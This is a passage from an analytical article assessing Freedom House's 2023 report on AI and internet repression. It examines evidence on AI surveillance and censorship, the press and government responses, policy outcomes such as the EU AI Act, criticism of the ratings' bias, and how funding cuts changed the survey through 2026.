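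Freedom House makes the same claim about surveillance but gives it much less support. It writes in the introduction that surveillance systems "rapidly trawl social media for signs of dissent", and that facial scans combined with huge datasets help identify and track prodemocracy protesters. A graphic repeats these points as risks to privacy, due process and freedom of assembly. Unlike disinformation and censorship, surveillance has no chapter of its own and no count of the countries involved.

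Freedom House also credits Steven Feldstein, whose 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment covered the worldwide spread of AI surveillance. That report's bibliography has 1,300 citations on government purchases in 75 countries. Some of the purchases were for ordinary security, such as equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The purchases show how far the technology has spread, but not that it made repression cheaper.

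Some later work makes the claim in general terms, such as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which describes "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of large-scale surveillance. Measurements are much rarer, and the most direct one, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), predates Freedom House's essay by several months. Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news data on 9,267 local protests, demands and threats. They identified about 28,000 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

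Local police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest. A year after buying it, they hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This is good evidence that AI replaced some police labour, but it doesn't establish that policing became cheaper overall, because the agencies also paid for software and cameras.

Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where unrest is common, so simply comparing areas would be misleading. The researchers instead used weather, since some conditions make protests more likely whatever the police own. Such weather increased unrest less in areas that had already bought more facial-recognition AI. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases, roughly a typical difference between areas, cut the effect of the weather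 by a quarter. The same increase cut it by half where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no detectable difference.

Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were a matter of choice, so areas with more AI may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked for this by looking at AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies, and found no similar effect. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result for AI alone is significant only at the 10 percent level, though it reaches the 5 percent level when they control for population. The researchers also say they don't regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

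Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, explain why AI may be much less useful for finding unknown opponents. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat to a government, and a system classifies people correctly 99 percent of the time. In a population of one million, it would find 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 harmless people. Only about one in 100 people flagged would be a threat. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more opponents.

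Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that better technology can't remove this trade-off. Their arithmetic is sound, but a government can still save a lot of labour, because checking about 10,000 people is far less work than checking a million. A brutal enough government may also not care much about the innocent people among them. Their stronger point is that punishing innocent people creates grievances, so a government may save labour and still provoke public anger.

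In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their COVID-19 health codes red. This took very little labour, but it also exposed the use of a public health system as a political tool.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when a state already has a suspect or a photograph on file. For example, Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023. Freedom House's claim about identifying protesters is therefore better supported than its claim about searching social media for signs of dissent.

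China, the country best known for digital control, also still depends on people in neighbourhood committees, local government and community police stations, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says it is unknown whether AI will make governments' monitoring of information more efficient overall, because the same models also produce far more text to sort through.

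### When governments still use blunt methods

Freedom House accepts that AI has not replaced older forms of censorship. The Belarusian government, for example, had blocked more than 9,000 websites. Freedom House also warns that automated filters may struggle with a surge of unexpected content during protests. Mass protests in Iran in 2022 and 2023 overwhelmed what Freedom House calls a technically advanced censorship apparatus, and the authorities cut internet connections instead.

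The Iranian case fits Yang's finding that censorship software is least accurate in a crisis, though Freedom House doesn't say how much of Iran's filtering used AI. The case also seriously limits the argument that AI makes censorship cheaper. A shutdown affects government supporters and businesses as well as protesters, and everyone notices it, so Iran's rulers provoked the anger that subtle censorship should have helped them avoid.

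Later evidence from Iran is similar. The authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women without hijab, but Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women continued to defy the dress code and that the cameras didn't prevent huge protests in January 2026. The government suppressed those protests with live ammunition, mass killing and another shutdown.

Blunt censorship has also become more sophisticated, often in ways that have little to do with AI. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House cites research showing that some Chinese provincial authorities blocked ten times as much content as the national system, the Great Firewall. Iran and Russia have tried to make shutdowns less disruptive by exempting some people or services. Vesteinsson writes that by May 2026, Iranian providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which gave customers who consented to surveillance access to the global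 internet at five times the normal price. Russia introduced a list of approved services that providers should keep running when they cut mobile connections, but during shutdowns around the Victory Day holiday in May 2026, people reported that they couldn't reach even the websites on the list.

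## How did the press, policymakers and researchers respond?

Journalists mostly presented the 2023 edition as a story about AI, though several gave as much weight to arrests and blocked websites. Governments later adopted some of Freedom House's recommendations, but they had begun work on those policies before the report came out, and no direct influence can be shown. Scholars have criticised Freedom House's ratings, mainly in studies of a different index, for relying on expert judgement and favouring US allies.

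### How much of the decline the press attributed to AI

TIME (2023) reported that internet freedom had declined "partially as a result of AI", which is close to the claim in Freedom House's press release. But Allie Funk, one of the essay's three authors, named other main causes when she explained the past decade's trend to the magazine. She cited the broader decline of democracy and the Chinese government's success in exporting its model of "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. She said AI was increasing the scale of repression but had not replaced the traditional forms.

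Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, reported in its opening sentence that AI was contributing to the decline but that "more traditional means of repression are to blame as well". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reported that governments were not giving up older methods. A Washington Post editorial of 15 October 2023 went further and attributed much of the deterioration to established technologies. The editorial's explanation fits the country scores best, since none of the largest drops in score depended on AI.

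The coverage was less reliable on the 22 countries with laws on automated moderation. Freedom House counted laws that "mandate or incentivize" the use of machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. Dawn wrote that these countries had "forced" platforms to use it, while TIME left out machine learning and described laws that require platforms to remove content. Funk also overstated one case, telling TIME that YouTube and Twitter now had to remove every post that "mentions" the BBC documentary about Narendra Modi, which would include news reports about the ban. The essay refers only to posts that share the film.

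Funk also gave TIME the example of Geneva, an AI system used against censorship. It automatically tests ways of modifying network traffic until it finds some that get past a government's filters.

In India, the news site The Wire (2023) led with the Modi government rather than AI, opening its article with Freedom House's judgement that expanding censorship was creating an uneven playing field before the 2024 election. It then described the rules on automated moderation. It also cited The Hindu's report that India had used four of the five conventional censorship methods Freedom House tracked. The exception was blocking virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. The article included no reply from the Indian government.

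A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington responded to the report by telling VOA that "China's Internet is free, open and orderly" and that a sovereign state may legitimately manage the internet by law. In the remarks VOA quoted, the spokesperson didn't dispute any specific finding.

Other governments had objected to earlier reports. After the 2021 edition of Freedom on the Net, a spokeswoman for Vietnam's foreign ministry accused Freedom House of relying on "incorrect information and prejudice", according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam refutes “unobjective” claim about Internet freedom* (2021). India's best-known rebuttal was to a separate Freedom House survey of political rights and civil liberties, Freedom in the World, which had downgraded the country from Free to Partly Free. The information ministry called that report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced" (Newslaundry, 2021).

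According to The Wire, the Indian government responded on internet shutdowns that officials must authorise each one under rules issued in 2017. That addresses whether the shutdowns were legal in India, but Freedom on the Net assesses whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate under international human rights principles.

### Existential risk and self-regulation

Freedom House wrote the essay during a public debate about existential risk, the possibility that future AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The essay doesn't dismiss that risk, but argues that the debate "should not be allowed to overshadow" the ways AI is already undermining internet freedom. Independent audits and more openness about how companies design and test AI, which Freedom House recommends, could help with both concerns.

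Freedom House also argues that governments can't leave the problem to companies. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Freedom House calls self-regulation "an important starting point" that needs meaningful oversight. Its main evidence is that technology companies had recently cut the staff who would have to keep such promises. Twitter (now X), for instance, dismissed experts on trust and safety, human rights and public policy after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

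These cuts are a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises, but the report's chapter on censorship shows that regulation can be dangerous too. Freedom House therefore recommends limits on what governments can demand. It wants courts to decide whether content is illegal, independent regulators to oversee the rules, and platforms to keep their protection from liability for most of what users post. It also wants people to have a human alternative to automated decisions and a way to appeal them.

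### What happened to the proposals

Freedom House urged the US government to finish the executive order on AI it was preparing and to include in it protections from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House had published in October 2022. The order President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, 26 days after the report came out, directed agencies to address algorithmic discrimination, among many other subjects. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

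An executive order is easy to undo, which is one reason Freedom House also asked Congress for binding, rights-based legislation. Congress has not passed such a law, but it did pass the much narrower TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in 2025. The act makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, and its rules on removing such images took effect in May 2026. Vesteinsson calls the criminal provisions an important step, but says civil society groups are concerned that the removal system lacks safeguards against false reports.

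Freedom House wanted the Federal Election Commission to prohibit candidates and parties from using AI-generated imagery to intentionally misrepresent candidates in election advertising. The commission had opened a petition on the subject for public comment in August 2023. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology people use. That ban mainly concerns people who falsely claim to speak or act for another candidate or party, so it covers much less than Freedom House had proposed.

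Freedom House came closest to getting what it wanted in the European Union, whose AI Act became law in 2024:

- **Labelling.** The act requires companies to mark AI-generated media in a form that machines can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions.
- **Impact assessments.** Public bodies and some private companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. Freedom House had asked for assessments wherever AI services put human rights at risk.
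- **Biometric and policing bans.** Freedom House wanted the act to prohibit facial recognition, predictive policing and real-time biometric identification. The final text bans the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases, and predictions of crime based solely on profiling a person. It also restricts police use of real-time identification in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

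The bans took effect in February 2025. The labelling rules and impact assessments were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems, in some cases to December 2027.

The timing of these policies doesn't show that the report influenced them, because Freedom House described the US order as already in development and the EU act as in final negotiations, and the election commission was already taking comments. Many other organisations were also campaigning for labels and for limits on facial recognition. Freedom House launched the report at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting in Kyoto in October 2023. Officials there could hear its recommendations, but the launch isn't evidence that they acted on them.

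### Expert judgement and alleged bias

The best-known scholarly criticism concerns Freedom in the World, an older Freedom House report that researchers use much more often than Freedom on the Net. In a 2016 article, the political scientist Nils Steiner compared its ratings with other measures of democracy to test whether Freedom House favours US allies. He found strong and consistent evidence of this bias before 1988, but less consistent evidence for later years.

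Another dispute is about whether experts have become too pessimistic. In the 2024 article *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Andrew Little and Anne Meng examined measures of democracy that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. These showed little global decline over the previous decade, although expert ratings, including Freedom House's, had fallen. Little and Meng suggested that changing standards among experts might explain part of the difference. Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues disagreed, arguing that these measures miss subtle ways of weakening democracy and that there was little evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

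Neither study tested Freedom on the Net. Many of its judgements depend on events that outsiders can check, such as a shutdown or a prison sentence, which probably limits how much a general mood can affect the scores. But researchers still have to decide whether an event is worth a point. The report found a thirteenth year of decline, but most of the 29 countries whose scores fell lost only one or two points, so a slight change in standards could move several countries into or out of that group.

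The allegation that Freedom on the Net aligns with US policy is also hard to settle. In 2023, when the State Department was a donor, Freedom House called for Congress to reform or repeal Section 702, a major US surveillance law, and to stop agencies from buying personal data without a warrant. *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2025) reported that the 2025 edition criticised the Trump administration for detaining foreign nationals over nonviolent online expression. According to *Freedom on the Net 2025* (Freedom House, 2025), half of the 18 countries rated Free lost points that year, including the United States and Germany.

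These examples show that Freedom House is willing to criticise the United States and its allies. They don't rule out a smaller bias towards them in the scores. A researcher could look for one by repeating Steiner's comparison using measures of online freedom.

### Funding and the smaller survey

The 2023 donors were Amazon, the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Google, the Hurford Foundation, the Internet Society, the Lilly Endowment, the New York Community Trust, the US State Department's human rights bureau and Verizon. Freedom House says that its donors "do not influence the organization's research priorities, report findings, or policy recommendations". This claim has some support, since Freedom House considered the voluntary commitments that Amazon and Google had both signed insufficient. But its support for limits on platforms' liability serves the interests of several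 donors.

The State Department was still a donor to the 2024 edition of Freedom on the Net, according to Freedom House. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign assistance, which Freedom House (2025) says removed the funding for Freedom on the Net. Wider cuts ended more than 80 percent of Freedom House's programmes and activities, and the organisation laid off many of its staff. Free Malaysia Today's *Internet freedom declines in US, Germany* (2025) notes that the US government had historically provided most of Freedom House's money, but describes the organisation as operating independently.

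Other donors kept the survey going. Freedom House (2025) lists Google, the Dutch foreign ministry and Proton, which sells a VPN, among the 2025 edition's supporters. A Proton manager also joined the panel at the launch of the 2026 edition, which recommends resisting laws that would force VPN providers to log their users' activity. Proton's involvement is a possible conflict of interest, though Freedom House had already defended access to anticensorship tools in 2023, when Proton wasn't on its list of donors.

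The loss of US funding changed how Freedom House produces the scores. Freedom House ended its longstanding contracts with the researchers who had drafted the country reports and proposed scores. For the 2025 edition, its own staff researched all 72 countries and reviewed the scores, then consulted independent experts on the scores for most countries. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* attributes this change to "budget constraints".

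Staff who apply one set of guidelines to every country may be more consistent than dozens of separate authors. But they may also miss local developments, and a country's score could now change because different people assessed it. Comparisons between 2024 and later editions therefore need more caution than those between earlier years. In editions from before 2019, a higher score meant less freedom, so those scores also need to be reversed before comparing them with later ones.

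In 2026 Freedom House paused coverage of 34 countries, probably for lack of money. It gave no reason when it announced the pause in a note in the new edition, but it did ask readers for donations to support the research. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that funding cuts affected Freedom House's ability to produce the survey, and that it could no longer work with local researchers in every country it assessed.

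The 38 remaining countries have about 71 percent of the world's internet users, compared with 88 percent for the 70 countries in 2023. This makes some headline figures misleading to compare. Hendrix and Jahangir put the share of users living in Free countries at 9.1 percent in 2026, and the 2023 figure was 17 percent. But people in Free countries that Freedom House no longer assesses are no longer counted, so the share could fall even if nobody became less free.

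### AI in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition covers AI much less and deals mainly with internet shutdowns and laws that require age checks. Vesteinsson writes that much of the AI policy debate has been about comprehensive regulation and safety, while recent laws have dealt with narrower problems. Australia, for example, extended its age restrictions to some AI companions, which are chatbots designed to simulate friendship or romance. In February 2026 the United Kingdom amended its law against creating nonconsensual sexual images so that it covers AI tools. British authorities also opened an investigation into Grok, the AI service on X, after the platform failed to remove such images.

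Vesteinsson supports the aims of many of these laws, but finds that governments can abuse even narrow ones. India's new labelling rules most closely match a 2023 recommendation. He calls labels a positive step, but India introduced them with the three-hour deadline for removing any content the authorities flag. Civil society groups fear that officials will use the deadline against independent journalism and satire.

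The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí made it a crime to use AI to imitate a person's image or voice without permission, or to intentionally spread AI-generated disinformation. The law has an exception for journalism, but in May 2026 authorities used the law to arrest two online journalists who had apparently covered a local gang's video alleging that the governor was corrupt. The governor dismissed the video as AI-generated, and Vesteinsson doesn't say whether it was. This is a more severe example of the liar's dividend than the Tamil Nadu recordings, because a politician called evidence fake and people who had reported on it were also arrested.

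The 2026 edition also discusses AI agents, services that carry out tasks independently. Vesteinsson writes that their rapid adoption is "already transforming the internet", but describes no case of a government using an agent to censor or monitor people. He gives only the general advice that societies should preserve open exchange and free expression as they adapt the internet to agents. At the launch event, Freedom House's Jennifer Brody recommended making internet freedom central to decisions about AI from the start, instead of trying to add protections later (Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*).
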